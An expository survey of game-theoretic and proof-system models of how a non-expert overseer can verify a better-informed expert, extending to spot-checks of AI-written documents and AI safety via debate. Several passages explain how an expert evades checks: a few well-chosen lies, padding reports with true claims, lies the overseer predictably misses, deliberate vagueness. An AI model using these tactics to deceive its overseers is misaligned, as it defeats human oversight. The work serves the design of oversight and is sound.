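At higher prices, the seller has to name more attributes. Below a price of 1, it doesn't need to talk, since the buyer would buy even after checking a random attribute and finding it bad. A seller that names only its best attribute can prove only that it has at least one good one, and above a price of about 1.67, the buyer would rather inspect an attribute the seller didn't name. Naming two works up to a price of 2, and naming three works up to about 2.33. Above that, no equilibrium lets the seller gain from talking.

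A seller who sets the price can take away the buyer's gain. Ball and Gao show that the seller does best either at the highest price that one of these equilibria can support or at a price where its talk conveys no information. In either case, the buyer gains no more than it would from a random check. In this example, the seller earns most by charging 3, where its talk conveys no information and the buyer gains nothing.

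Ball and Gao also calculate how well one check can separate good products from bad ones. A seller whose product has two good attributes can claim it has three, and the buyer notices only if it checks the false one. On average, a product with two good attributes must therefore sell at least two-thirds as often as one with three. The same reasoning applies at every step, so if a product with 100 good attributes always sells, one with 50 must sell at least half the time. This limit comes only from the seller's incentives, so commitment would not remove it. Carroll and Egorov's firm can learn everything about a hundred skills from one check, but when the decision is yes or no, one check hardly separates a product with 99 good attributes from one with 100.

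More checks help a great deal if the expert chooses what to check. In the example, a buyer who can check two attributes asks the seller for the best two and buys only if both are good. The buyer then decides as well as if they knew every attribute, which two random checks would not achieve. More generally, an overseer who wants to say yes whenever at least m facts are good needs only m checks, however many facts there are, because the expert can point to m good facts and the overseer can check them all.

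With fewer checks than that, Ball and Gao find equilibria similar to those with one check, and these still exist if the buyer sees each result before choosing the next attribute. But extra checks can make it harder for a seller to persuade the buyer by naming a single attribute. In the example, a buyer with two checks stops relying on such a recommendation at a price of 1.25 instead of 1.67, because it would rather check two attributes that the seller left out.

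### When the overseer sees only a noisy signal

In all these models, checking a fact establishes it with certainty. Many overseers have only a rough indicator, such as a worker's sales record. In *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, Silva (2024) asks whether a firm with such a record should also ask workers to appraise themselves before it decides whom to promote. Each worker knows their own ability and wants a promotion whatever that ability is.

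Self-appraisal is worthless if the signal is what Silva calls "ordered". This means the firm can rank the possible records so that a higher record always favors every worker who deserves promotion over every worker who doesn't. Suppose ability is a single number and better workers tend to sell more. A minimum sales figure is then the best standard for telling any good worker from a bad one. If the firm offers several minimums, everyone chooses the lowest, and commitment doesn't help either.

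The answer changes when workers can be good in different ways. Suppose three workers in ten are strong designers, each worth 2 to the firm if it promotes them. One in ten is a strong salesperson, worth 1, and the other six are weak workers who would each cost the firm 1 if promoted. The record shows only whether a worker's best results were in design or in sales. Strong workers do best in their own field three-quarters of the time, and weak workers are equally likely to do best in either.

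Without self-appraisals, the firm promotes everyone whose best results were in design and gains 0.175 per worker. If it asks workers which area to judge them on, designers choose design and salespeople choose sales. Weak workers have the same chance of promotion whichever they choose, and the firm's gain rises to 0.225 per worker. The firm would follow this policy even without committing to it in advance, provided that between a twelfth and a quarter of the weak workers choose sales.

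Silva proves that such "evaluation tracks" help in a wide range of cases when skills are independent and outstanding ability in any one skill is enough to deserve promotion. As in Carroll and Egorov's model, talk is useful when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

A check with random errors can also make a seller's claims useful. Suppose a buyer's inspection sometimes reports a product's true quality and otherwise reports some other quality at random. Under some conditions, the buyer's best policy is to ask the seller for the exact quality and buy only if the inspection result matches. A seller with a good product tells the truth because an exaggerated claim is less likely to match.

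The expert may know which check is reliable. In another of Silva's examples, an editor consults several referees, only one of whom can judge the paper, and the author knows which one. The editor does best by letting the author choose the referee and then following that referee's verdict. This works only if even an author with the worst paper would prefer the competent referee to an ignorant one.

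### What a more knowledgeable expert strains

The four models ask different things of the overseer.

| Model | Decision | What the overseer must know | Need for commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Rubinstein | Yes or no | Which combinations of facts deserve a yes, and how common each is | None |
| Carroll and Egorov | Graded | Exactly how the expert gains from each impression it makes | None when checks are free |
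| Ball and Gao | Yes or no | What each number of good attributes is worth, and how likely it is | None |
| Silva | Yes or no | How common each type of expert is, and which signals each type tends to produce | None |

An overseer's inability to commit is therefore a smaller obstacle than its lack of knowledge. Carroll and Egorov's method comes closest to suiting a non-expert, because the overseer doesn't have to know how common different facts are. The expert must know its own facts accurately, which is easier for a more knowledgeable expert. But the overseer must still know which facts matter and understand the expert's motives precisely. If the expert earns a bonus for appearing to reach a total of 1 and the overseer doesn't know about the bonus, the expert has the same reason to lie as the candidate facing a hiring threshold.

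The expert must also be unable to predict the check. A lawyer who knew how the judge's coin would land could misreport the other witness every time, and the judge would again be wrong a third of the time. Silva notes that the firm gains nothing from self-appraisals if workers see their records before writing the appraisals. An overseer can reduce this risk by choosing what to check at random, after the expert has made its full report.

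A random draw doesn't help if the expert can predict what the overseer will fail to notice. Suppose the judge overlooks half of all false statements even when investigating the right witness. If lawyers can't tell which lies the judge will overlook, the error rate rises from one in six to one in four. If they can tell, and always have such a lie available, the rate is one in three, the same as with no check. An expert who knows far more than the overseer may well be able to find such lies.

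## How often must reports be checked, and what must a caught liar lose?

In the models with a single check, a caught liar loses only the decision it hoped for. Many overseers can do more, such as fining the expert or never hiring it again. An overseer that can impose a heavier penalty doesn't have to check as often.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an adviser gets u if it tells the truth, w if it lies and the foundation accepts the lie, and c if the foundation catches it. If the foundation detects a lie with probability p, lying brings the adviser (1 − p)w + pc on average. The adviser does at least as well by telling the truth if

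p ≥ (w − u)/(w − c).

| Truth pays (u) | An accepted lie pays (w) | A caught lie pays (c) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | −9 | 10% |

The adviser in the first row has a good project and would risk losing 0.8 if it lied to gain another 0.2, so a modest chance of detection keeps it honest. The adviser in the second row gets nothing if it tells the truth and nothing if it is caught lying, so it lies unless detection is certain. With a fine of 9, catching one lie in ten is enough to keep it honest.

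Equivalently, a caught liar must lose at least (1 − p)/p times as much as a successful liar gains, with both measured against telling the truth. The loss must be at least as large as the gain if the foundation detects half of all lies, and at least 99 times the gain if it detects one in a hundred.

Checks therefore deter only experts with something to lose, such as a consultancy that expects years of further contracts. A firm about to close has very little to lose, and the foundation can't collect a fine from a firm with no money.

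Here p is the chance that the overseer detects the lie, which may be much lower than the chance that it checks the report. An overseer that recognizes only half the lies it examines must check twice as many reports, which means 40% of them in the first row. If it recognizes fewer than one lie in five, it can't deter the adviser in that row even by checking every report.

### Checking bold claims more often

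Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how few reports an overseer needs to check if bigger claims are checked more often. In their example, students grade their own home exams on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teacher can call some students in for a supervised test.

The best rule guarantees every student a minimum grade g. A student who claims g or less receives g without a check. The teacher checks a student who claims a higher grade t with probability (t − g)/(t + f), and gives anyone caught lying −f, the lowest grade the school allows. This is the deterrence condition with w = t, u = g and c = −f. A false claim above g earns g on average, however high the claim, which is never more than the student would get by telling the truth.

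Meir and colleagues require that truth-telling always be a student's best choice and that honest students never get less than they deserve. They prove that no other rule that meets these requirements can reduce both the number of checks and the amount by which grades are too high. The table shows the trade-off when every level of ability is equally common.

| Minimum grade | Average excess in grades | Students checked if a liar gets 0 | Students checked if a liar gets −1 | Students checked if a liar gets −9 |
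|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% | 1% |

The minimum grade reduces the number of checks needed because it gives the weakest students something to lose. With neither a minimum grade nor a penalty, the teacher has to check everyone who claims a grade above zero.

Fewer checks are needed when few people are near the bottom. Using the real distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, Meir and colleagues find that checking 20% of students keeps the average excess below 5% of the grade, even if the worst a caught liar can get is a zero. They also apply the rule to American income tax in 2013. Honest taxpayers kept at least 60% of their income, so if caught cheats lost all of theirs, auditing 30% of people would be enough to make everyone report truthfully. If the government capped the tax rate at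 25%, it would need to audit only 14.6% of people and would give up an average of 0.3% of income.

Penalties are harder to use when checks are noisy, because an honest student can score below their claim on a bad day. In the simplest rule that Meir and colleagues propose for this case, the teacher checks each student with a probability equal to the claimed grade t. An unchecked student gets t + 1/4, and a checked student gets twice the test score, minus 3/4, regardless of the claim. Exaggerating raises the grade of an unchecked student but makes a check more likely, and students do best by claiming exactly the score they expect.

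If all levels of ability are equally common, this rule checks half the students and leaves grades 0.083 too high on average. With perfect checks and the same maximum penalty, the teacher could get the same average error by checking 11% of students. Meir and colleagues don't know whether a better rule exists for noisy checks.

### A few checks on a long report

So far a check has settled whether a whole report is true. A report with 200 claims is a different problem, because an overseer with time for ten checks will miss most of it. If one claim is false and the overseer picks ten at random, it finds the false one 10/200 = 5% of the time. If twenty claims are false, the chance that it finds at least one is

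1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) = 66%.

Ten checks are therefore a fair test of whether a report is full of errors but a very poor test of whether it contains a single important one. By the deterrence condition, deterring an expert who needs only one lie takes a loss of 19 times what the lie gains. Deterring an expert from telling twenty lies, each worth as much as that one, takes a loss of only about ten times the gain from a single lie. An expert planning to deceive the overseer thus does best to tell only a few, well-chosen lies.

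Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how much an overseer should trust a document that has passed a partial check. They have in mind summaries and descriptions written by AI for digital libraries, where staff can check only a fraction of the claims. In their main case, half of all documents are reliable and contain no false claims, and the rest contain a fixed number. A document passes if every claim in a random sample is true. If an unreliable document passes with probability q, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a document that has passed is reliable:

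1/(1 + q).

Suppose an overseer initially gives a 200-claim report a 50% chance of being reliable, meaning that it contains no false claims. After the report passes ten random checks, that chance rises to 75% if unreliable reports contain twenty false claims, but only to 51% if they contain one.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on documents assembled from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of claims that other researchers had labeled as supported by evidence or not. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents and simulated 20 checks of each. In one FEVEROUS test, each unreliable document contained two false claims, and each check covered five claims. Lengthening the documents from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of unreliable documents that passed from 22% to 88%, and lowered the chance that a passing document was reliable from 82% to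 53%. The results on FEVER were nearly identical.

The simulation confirms the arithmetic more than it tests real checking, because the simulated reviewer never misjudged a claim it sampled and no AI system wrote the documents. Real reviewers would presumably do worse.

The formula also gives the number of checks an overseer needs. If each unreliable document contains two false claims, that number grows in proportion to the document's length.

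| Claims in the document | Checks needed for 80% confidence | Checks needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 |
| 200 | 100 | 133 |

Long documents need far fewer checks if the number of false claims grows with the document's length. Suppose one claim in ten is false in an unreliable document. Then 13 checks give 80% confidence in a 200-claim document, and 14 are enough at any length. Long documents need many checks only when they might contain just a few errors.

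An expert can exploit this by padding its report with true claims. If it surrounds one false claim with 399 true ones instead of 199, ten checks have a 2.5% chance of finding the lie, and the loss needed to deter it rises from 19 to 39 times the gain. Bańka and Chudziak recommend more checks for longer documents or a limit on length.

The overseer can also concentrate on the claims that matter. If its decision depends on only 20 of the 200 claims, ten checks among those 20 find a single false one half the time, and the expert then needs to lose only as much as it would gain. But a non-expert may not know which 20 those are. (Computer scientists have designed proofs in which any error spreads widely enough for a few random checks to find it, but an ordinary report doesn't have this property.)

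### When the only penalty is the overseer's opinion

An overseer who catches an expert lying can often only change its own decision, because it can't fine or dismiss the expert. How much this hurts the expert depends on what the expert wants. In several models, the overseer detects each lie with a fixed probability, but their conclusions seem to conflict.

The most hopeful result comes from Balbuzanov's *Lies and consequences* (2019), which shows that complete honesty can be an equilibrium even if the overseer detects fewer than half of all lies. The expert in this model, like Crawford and Sobel's adviser, shares some of the overseer's aims.

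Suppose the foundation's adviser wants a grant 0.2 larger than its project deserves, a bias at which cheap talk removes only 27% of the foundation's loss. An adviser whose project has quality 0.3 wants a grant of 0.5, and could claim that the quality is 0.5. In an honest equilibrium nobody lies, so the foundation may believe anything about an adviser it catches. Suppose it responds to this lie with a grant of either 0 or 1, each 0.5 away from what the adviser wants. If the foundation detects 20% of lies, the adviser's average loss is 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05 from lying and 0.2² = 0.04 from telling the truth, so it tells the truth.

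At this bias, if the foundation detects between 20% and about 87% of lies, there is an equilibrium in which every adviser states its exact quality. At a bias of 0.05, detecting about 1% is enough.

Honesty fails above the upper limit because some advisers would lie in order to be caught. Suppose the foundation detects 98% of lies and catches an adviser who falsely claimed a quality of 0.1. If the foundation responds with a grant of 1, an adviser at 0.8 can make the same false claim and almost always get the grant it wants. If it responds with 0.6, an adviser at 0.4 can do the same. If it gives nothing, an adviser with a worthless project loses nothing by claiming 0.1 and occasionally escapes detection. Any response therefore gives some adviser a reason to lie. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, summarize Balbuzanov's result as requiring a small bias and an intermediate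 rate of detection.

Balbuzanov's expert dislikes grants that are too large or too small, so an extreme response punishes it. In a 2018 paper that Sadakane and Tam also describe, Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas studied experts who always want more. Under some restrictions on how the overseer interprets unexpected messages, their model has one informative equilibrium, in which the worst experts claim to be among the best and everyone else tells the truth.

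Suppose the foundation detects half of all lies and the adviser cares only about its average grant. Advisers with projects below 0.4 then claim a quality above 0.6. The foundation gives 0.2, their average quality, to those it catches. It gives 0.6 to everyone else who claims above 0.6, because it knows that some of them are liars. Lying therefore brings 0.4 on average, so advisers above 0.4 do better by telling the truth. The foundation believes claims between 0.4 and 0.6, because a liar would get more by claiming above 0.6.

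| Lies detected | Advisers who lie | Claims the foundation can believe | Loss | Share of the original loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.076 | 9% |
| 50% | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.059 | 30% |
| 80% | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.026 | 69% |
| 90% | Below 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.011 | 87% |

Better detection always helps in this example, though only a little at first. The advisers with the worst projects keep lying because they have the least to lose if the foundation takes them for typical liars.

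Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, find that weak lie detection may achieve nothing. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, their adviser commits to a pattern of truth and lies before learning the facts. Suppose one project in three is good, the adviser always wants funding, and the foundation funds a project if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without detection, the adviser calls every good project and half of the bad ones good. The foundation funds two-thirds of all projects, and since half of these are bad, it gains nothing from the advice.

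If the foundation can detect a quarter of lies, claims that survive checking become more credible, so the adviser lies about two-thirds of bad projects. If it can detect half, the adviser lies about all of them. In both cases the foundation still funds two-thirds of projects and gains nothing. Detection begins to help only above 50%, because the adviser has no more bad projects to lie about. At 75%, the foundation funds 53% of projects, compared with the 33% it would fund if it knew the truth.

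At these higher rates, the adviser also calls some good projects bad. If the foundation catches this lie, it learns that the project is good and funds it. If it catches no lie, it is still just willing to fund the project, because the adviser has mixed enough good projects in with the bad ones.

Min and Ederer find that when there are more than two possible facts, even strong detection does not help. An adviser can lie in every case, for example by calling the best projects worthless and the worst ones excellent. The foundation learns to interpret these statements, but it learns nothing more from catching a lie, because every statement is a lie. This result depends on the adviser not caring about being caught, and a small fine for each detected lie would make the strategy expensive.

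Better detection can even hurt the overseer if the expert may break its commitment. In the example with one good project in three, suppose the adviser's commitment holds only a third of the time. The foundation then gains something if it detects 20% of lies but nothing if it detects 40%. At 20%, the adviser can't make its claims persuasive enough to win funding, so its best option with a good project is to call it bad and hope the foundation catches the lie.

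These models reach different results about weak detection because their experts can respond to it differently. Min and Ederer's expert sets a policy in advance and can add lies until they cancel any credibility that detection creates. An expert who decides what to say case by case can't commit to such a policy. The more hopeful results therefore suit a single report from an independent adviser, while Min and Ederer's suits an organization with settled rules about what it tells the public.

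### Who makes the overseer check?

A fixed detection rate also assumes that someone keeps checking. If every expert is honest, checks find no lies and the overseer saves money by skipping them. Once experts expect the overseer to skip checks, they have no reason to be honest.

Suppose advisers face the payoffs from the first row of the deterrence table, where a 20% chance of detection keeps them honest. A check costs the foundation 1 and always exposes a lie, while an accepted lie costs it 20. If the foundation can't commit to checking, both sides randomize in the only equilibrium. Advisers lie in 5% of reports, so the expected loss a check prevents equals its cost (0.05 × 20 = 1). The foundation checks 20% of reports, which leaves advisers indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The foundation loses an average of 1 per report, whether it checks the report or accepts it unchecked.

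If the foundation could bind itself to check 20% of reports, advisers would tell the truth and each report would cost it only 0.2.

Heavier penalties make this difference larger. If a caught liar gets −9 instead of 0, the required detection rate falls from 20% to 2%. With commitment, the cost per report falls to 0.02. Without commitment, the heavier penalty doesn't help the foundation, which responds by checking less. Advisers still lie in 5% of reports, and the cost per report is still 1.

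The formal study of costly checks began with Robert Townsend's 1979 work on contracts. In the classic application, lending, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender pays for an audit only if the borrower says it can't repay in full. Townsend's contracts rely on payments between the two sides, which many overseers can't use.

Ben-Porath and colleagues solved a version without payments in 2014. Suppose headquarters can fund one of two divisions. Each division privately knows its project's value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Headquarters can check a division's value at a cost of 0.08. The best rule names one division as the favorite in advance. If the other division claims less than 0.4, the favorite gets the money without a check. Otherwise, headquarters checks whichever division makes the higher claim and funds it if the claim is true.

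Both divisions tell the truth under this rule. Headquarters gains 0.61 on average after paying for checks, compared with 0.59 if it always checks the higher claim and 0.50 if it picks a division blindly. The rule saves money because headquarters doesn't check when the less favored division has little to offer.

Headquarters has to commit to this rule in advance. The rule requires it to pay for a check 60% of the time, but it always expects the claim to be true, so when a check is due it would rather save the 0.08. Many overseers face this problem after a long run of honest reports. They can address it by paying for the checks in advance or by paying an inspector to carry them out.

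### Checking without a binding promise

Sadakane and Tam show how much an overseer can achieve when it hears the claim before deciding whether to check it. A check costs k and reveals whether the claim is true, but it doesn't reveal the truth if the claim is false. In their model, the expert always wants a higher decision, and the facts are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

In the equilibrium that is best for the overseer, experts fall into three groups. Those at the top state their exact quality. Those at the bottom each imitate one of them, and the overseer checks these precise claims at random. Experts in the middle make a vague claim that the overseer never checks. Their group has a width of 2√k, and the overseer's total loss, including the cost of checking, is

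(2√k)³/12 + k(1 − 2√k).

The loss is 0.029 if a check costs 0.04 and 0.009 if it costs 0.01, compared with 0.083 for an overseer who learns nothing.

Among the experts who make any given precise claim, just enough are lying to make checking worthwhile. When a check costs 0.04, for example, about 4% of claims to be at the very top are false. Whatever a check costs, fewer than one expert in ten lies.

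The information from the checks is worth exactly what the checks cost, so that information alone leaves the overseer no better off. The overseer gains because the checks deter experts in the middle from claiming to be at the top. If a check exposed that lie, the overseer would take the expert for one of the worst.

For this reason, the overseer does better with a check that shows only whether a report is true than with an equally costly one that reveals the exact facts. If the check reveals the exact facts, a mediocre expert risks nothing by exaggerating, because the check will show that it is mediocre. All experts then exaggerate, and the overseer has to check everyone or no one. At a cost of 0.04 per check, it checks everyone and loses 0.04, compared with 0.029 under the true-or-false check. This is encouraging for non-experts, who may be able to tell that a citation doesn't support a claim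 even when they can't work out what is true.

The method works only if the overseer is suspicious enough. When the overseer already thinks highly of the expert, lies are too rare to justify a check, so the threat of checking is no longer credible. If a check costs 0.16, this happens once the expected quality reaches 0.8. An overseer may therefore find it hardest to keep checking an expert with an excellent record.

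Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, studies an expert who doesn't know how easily the overseer can check a report. A politician, for example, may not know whether a voter has easy access to a fact-check. Experts above a threshold tell the truth, and those below it lie by imitating them. In an example with three equally likely facts, Shaver shows that as checking becomes almost effortless, the overseer checks nearly every report, but the worst experts still lie. If they stopped, the overseer would have no reason to check, and they would start lying again.

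The overseer checks only when its cost of checking is low, so the information it gets is worth more than what it pays on average. In Sadakane and Tam's model, where everyone knows the cost of checking, the information is worth the same as what the overseer pays on average.

### Can cheaper checks make experts vaguer?

An expert can avoid a check by saying less. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) study a government or company speaking to a large audience, some of whom find it harder than others to check what they are told. The speaker decides in advance how informative its public messages will be, and whatever it presents as proof must be true. They conclude that when checking becomes easier, the speaker makes its messages less informative, because bold claims attract scrutiny. When checking becomes easier still, the speaker turns to falsifying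 results and eventually to repression.

Lukyanov and Safaryan contrast this with a 2023 model by Ludmila Matysková and Alfonso Montes, in which a single listener can pay to learn more. In that model, the speaker may say more as learning becomes cheaper, to keep the listener from investigating. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the audience's size and on what the speaker can commit to.

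The argument for vagueness is plausible, but its model provides weaker support than the other results on checking. Under Lukyanov and Safaryan's payoff formula, the speaker does best when the public knows the truth for certain, which is a reason to reveal more.

A penalty for false statements gives an expert a reason to make statements too vague to be false. For example, "the trial went well" is safer for the expert than "the trial met all six targets". An overseer who can check only a few claims can respond by asking for specific ones. If the overseer knows that the expert has the answer, they can treat a refusal as bad news.

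## Can a few checks cover a report too long or too hard to check in full?

If one claim in a report of 200 is false, checking ten claims at random will find it only 5% of the time. In a long argument, one false step can overturn the conclusion. The overseer can ask the expert to write the report in a form that spreads any error across many places, so that a few checks are likely to find it. The overseer can also bring in a rival who gains by pointing out the error, or demand a proof that a computer can check in full. Each remedy works only for some kinds of advice.

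### A schedule with one conflict

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what spot checks achieve when an organizer reviews a conference schedule written by a language model. The schedule has ten sessions, and the model claims that nothing clashes. For the claim to be true, 100 requirements must hold. Each of the ten sessions must fit the availability of its room and speakers, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions must meet two requirements, one ruling out a room clash and the other a speaker clash. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, one requirement fails, but the other 99 may hold.

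An organizer who checks one requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding this conflict. Suppose the organizer does only nine checks in ten correctly and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a schedule that has a conflict. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the schedule must then pass 332 random checks, more than three times the number of requirements. An organizer who never made a mistake would still need 299, because some draws repeat earlier ones. If that organizer crossed off each requirement after checking it, 95 checks would be enough, but checking all 100 would take little more work.

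Follow-up questions to the model can't replace random draws. The model's answers influence what the organizer asks next, so the chance that these questions will expose a conflict is unknown. Only draws from a complete list that the organizer wrote beforehand count as evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another freely. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false initial answers and 67% of its true ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the false answers and 25% of the true ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to ask about the steps that mattered.

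### Making one error show up in many places

Some reports allow a much better check. Suppose one table lists how much of each of 20 materials a builder needs at each of 20 sites, and another lists the price of each material in each of 20 years. The adviser combines them into a third table of 400 costs, one for each site and year, but one cost is false. If the foundation recalculates one cost at random, it has a 1 in 400 chance of finding the false one.

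The foundation does better if it checks totals. It tosses a coin for each year, adds up each material's prices over the years that came up heads, and works out what each site should cost over those years. It then compares these costs with the totals of the adviser's figures for the same years. The false cost makes a total wrong if its year is chosen, which happens half the time.

Several false costs at the same site might cancel out, but in no more than half of the selections, because for any choice of the other years, the totals can't match both with and without a falsified year. Five random selections therefore catch an error of any size at least about 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use this test, which Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, as an example of a check whose power doesn't depend on how many entries are false.

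For a table with 20 rows and columns, five such tests take 11,700 arithmetic operations, compared with 15,600 for recalculating the whole table. The saving grows with the size of the table. With 1,000 rows and columns, ten tests take about 3% of the work of recalculating it and miss an error less than once in a thousand times.

Freivalds' test is a simple case of an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier must accept true claims from an honest prover and reject false ones with high probability, whatever the prover does.

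In a standard illustration, a color-blind verifier holds two balls, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same color, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the verifier strong evidence that the colors differ, even though the verifier cannot see the difference.

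In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem shows that the verifier can also check a claim without questioning the prover. Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several colleagues proved it in the 1990s. It applies to any claim with a proof that a computer could check line by line. The prover can rewrite such a proof in a longer form, and the verifier then reads only a few randomly chosen symbols of it. A correct proof always passes, but if the claim is false, whatever the prover writes fails at least half the time. The verifier reads the same number of symbols however long the original proof is.

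To rewrite a report that contains just two figures, the prover plots them as points, draws the straight line through them, and lists the line's height at 1,000 positions. Changing one figure gives a different line, and two different lines cross at most once, so the new list differs from the old one in at least 999 places. For 100 figures, the prover uses a more flexible curve. Two different such curves can meet at no more than 99 points, so changing one figure changes at least 9,901 heights in a list of 10,000.

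The verifier first tests whether the list follows a single curve, or comes close, so the prover can't patch two together. The rules that each step of the argument must obey become equations between curves. If one step breaks a rule, two curves that should be the same are different, so they disagree almost everywhere. The full theorem needs more techniques to keep the number of look-ups fixed.

This method requires the expert to first express the entire argument in formal terms, and to fix the text before learning where the verifier will look. The symbols the verifier reads mean nothing to a person, who learns that the claim is true but not why.

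### When the steps depend on human judgment

Most advice contains steps that no formal rule can settle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract, where only a person can judge whether each passage is acceptable. Theorists represent such judgments as an oracle, which answers questions by a process nobody can see. The rewriting described above then fails because it has no known rules to turn into equations.

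Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no kind of interactive proof works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the conclusion depends on all of the oracle's answers, a single false answer can change it, so the verifier has to check them all.

A few checks can be enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small share of the judgments behind it are wrong. Suppose a conclusion would survive errors in up to 5% of its judgments. An expert who wants a false conclusion must then falsify more than 5%, and 59 random checks would catch at least one false judgment 95% of the time, whether the report rests on a thousand judgments or a million. Chen and colleagues' protocols use this idea and also verify the mechanical steps that connect one judgment to the next.

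An overseer can sometimes protect a conclusion against a careless judge by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help if the conclusion itself depends on one fact, such as a clause that makes the whole contract void.

### A rival who can point to the error

A rival expert can save the overseer from having to search. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an example, based on a 1995 paper by Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi, in which a judge must decide how much damage one lawyer's client did to the other's. Lawyer 1 wants a high figure and lawyer 2 a low one. Both know the true figure, but only lawyer 2 has evidence, and it is very weak. For each false figure, lawyer 2 has a document proving that the damage was not that amount, but may show only one of these documents.

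Without lawyer 1, this evidence is almost useless, because it rules out only one figure. But suppose lawyer 1 names a figure, and then lawyer 2 shows a document and names another. The judge accepts lawyer 1's figure unless the document rules it out, in which case the judge accepts lawyer 2's.

If the true damage is $60,000 and lawyer 1 claims $100,000, lawyer 2 refutes the claim and says there was no damage. If lawyer 1 claims $60,000, lawyer 2 has no document that refutes it. Lawyer 1 therefore tells the truth, and the judge learns the exact figure from a single document. As Ben-Porath and colleagues point out, the judge doesn't need to know what the lawyers want or which figures are possible.

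Here the rival both detects the lie and penalizes it. Suppose lawyer 2 can find the refuting document only some of the time. Lawyer 1 gets $60,000 by telling the truth. By claiming $100,000, lawyer 1 gets the full amount if lawyer 2 can't refute the claim and nothing if lawyer 2 can. By the deterrence condition, lawyer 2 must be able to refute the lie at least 40% of the time, or at least 90% if the true damage is only $10,000.

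The method also depends on the lawyers' interests staying opposed. If lawyer 1's client paid lawyer 2 to keep quiet, the judge would accept the false figure.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, that competition can protect an overseer who doesn't know how to interpret silence. With a single adviser, a foundation that gives 0.5 after silence has a loss of 0.042. If a rival holds the same certificate and wants the smallest possible grant, the rival shows every certificate below 0.5 and the adviser shows every one above it. The foundation's loss then falls to zero, even though it never learns to be skeptical of silence.

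### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed overseeing AI systems that know more than their judges by having a rival system argue against them. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

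Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a debate can narrow a large disagreement. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to 2²⁰, or about a million. She splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the counts must be false too. Bob picks a false one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After twenty splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Alice can't win with a false total if Bob plays well, even though the judge does only twenty additions and one test.

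In principle, debates of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. According to Chen and colleagues, debate has the advantage that it still works when some steps depend on human judgment. The rival finds the disputed judgment, so the judge has to make only that one.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognize a digit from six random pixels. Two debaters each named a digit, one honestly and one not, and took turns revealing pixels of their choice. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debates may have helped partly because the judge only had to choose between two digits.

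The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them, so every pixel they showed was hard evidence. Irving and colleagues note that debate needs such evidence. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

The original theory also assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, drops this assumption. One debater writes out the whole argument step by step. The other reads it and may object to one step, and the judge examines only that step. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

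That number can still be large when people's judgments vary. In that case, the first debater states the probability of each possible answer at each step, and the judge settles an objection by collecting many judgments on the disputed step. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the protocol with its constants. Even at the lowest sensitivity to small errors that their theorems cover, the judge would need about 20 million samples. Researchers rarely try to keep the constants small in proofs of this kind, so the judge may need far fewer samples in practice.

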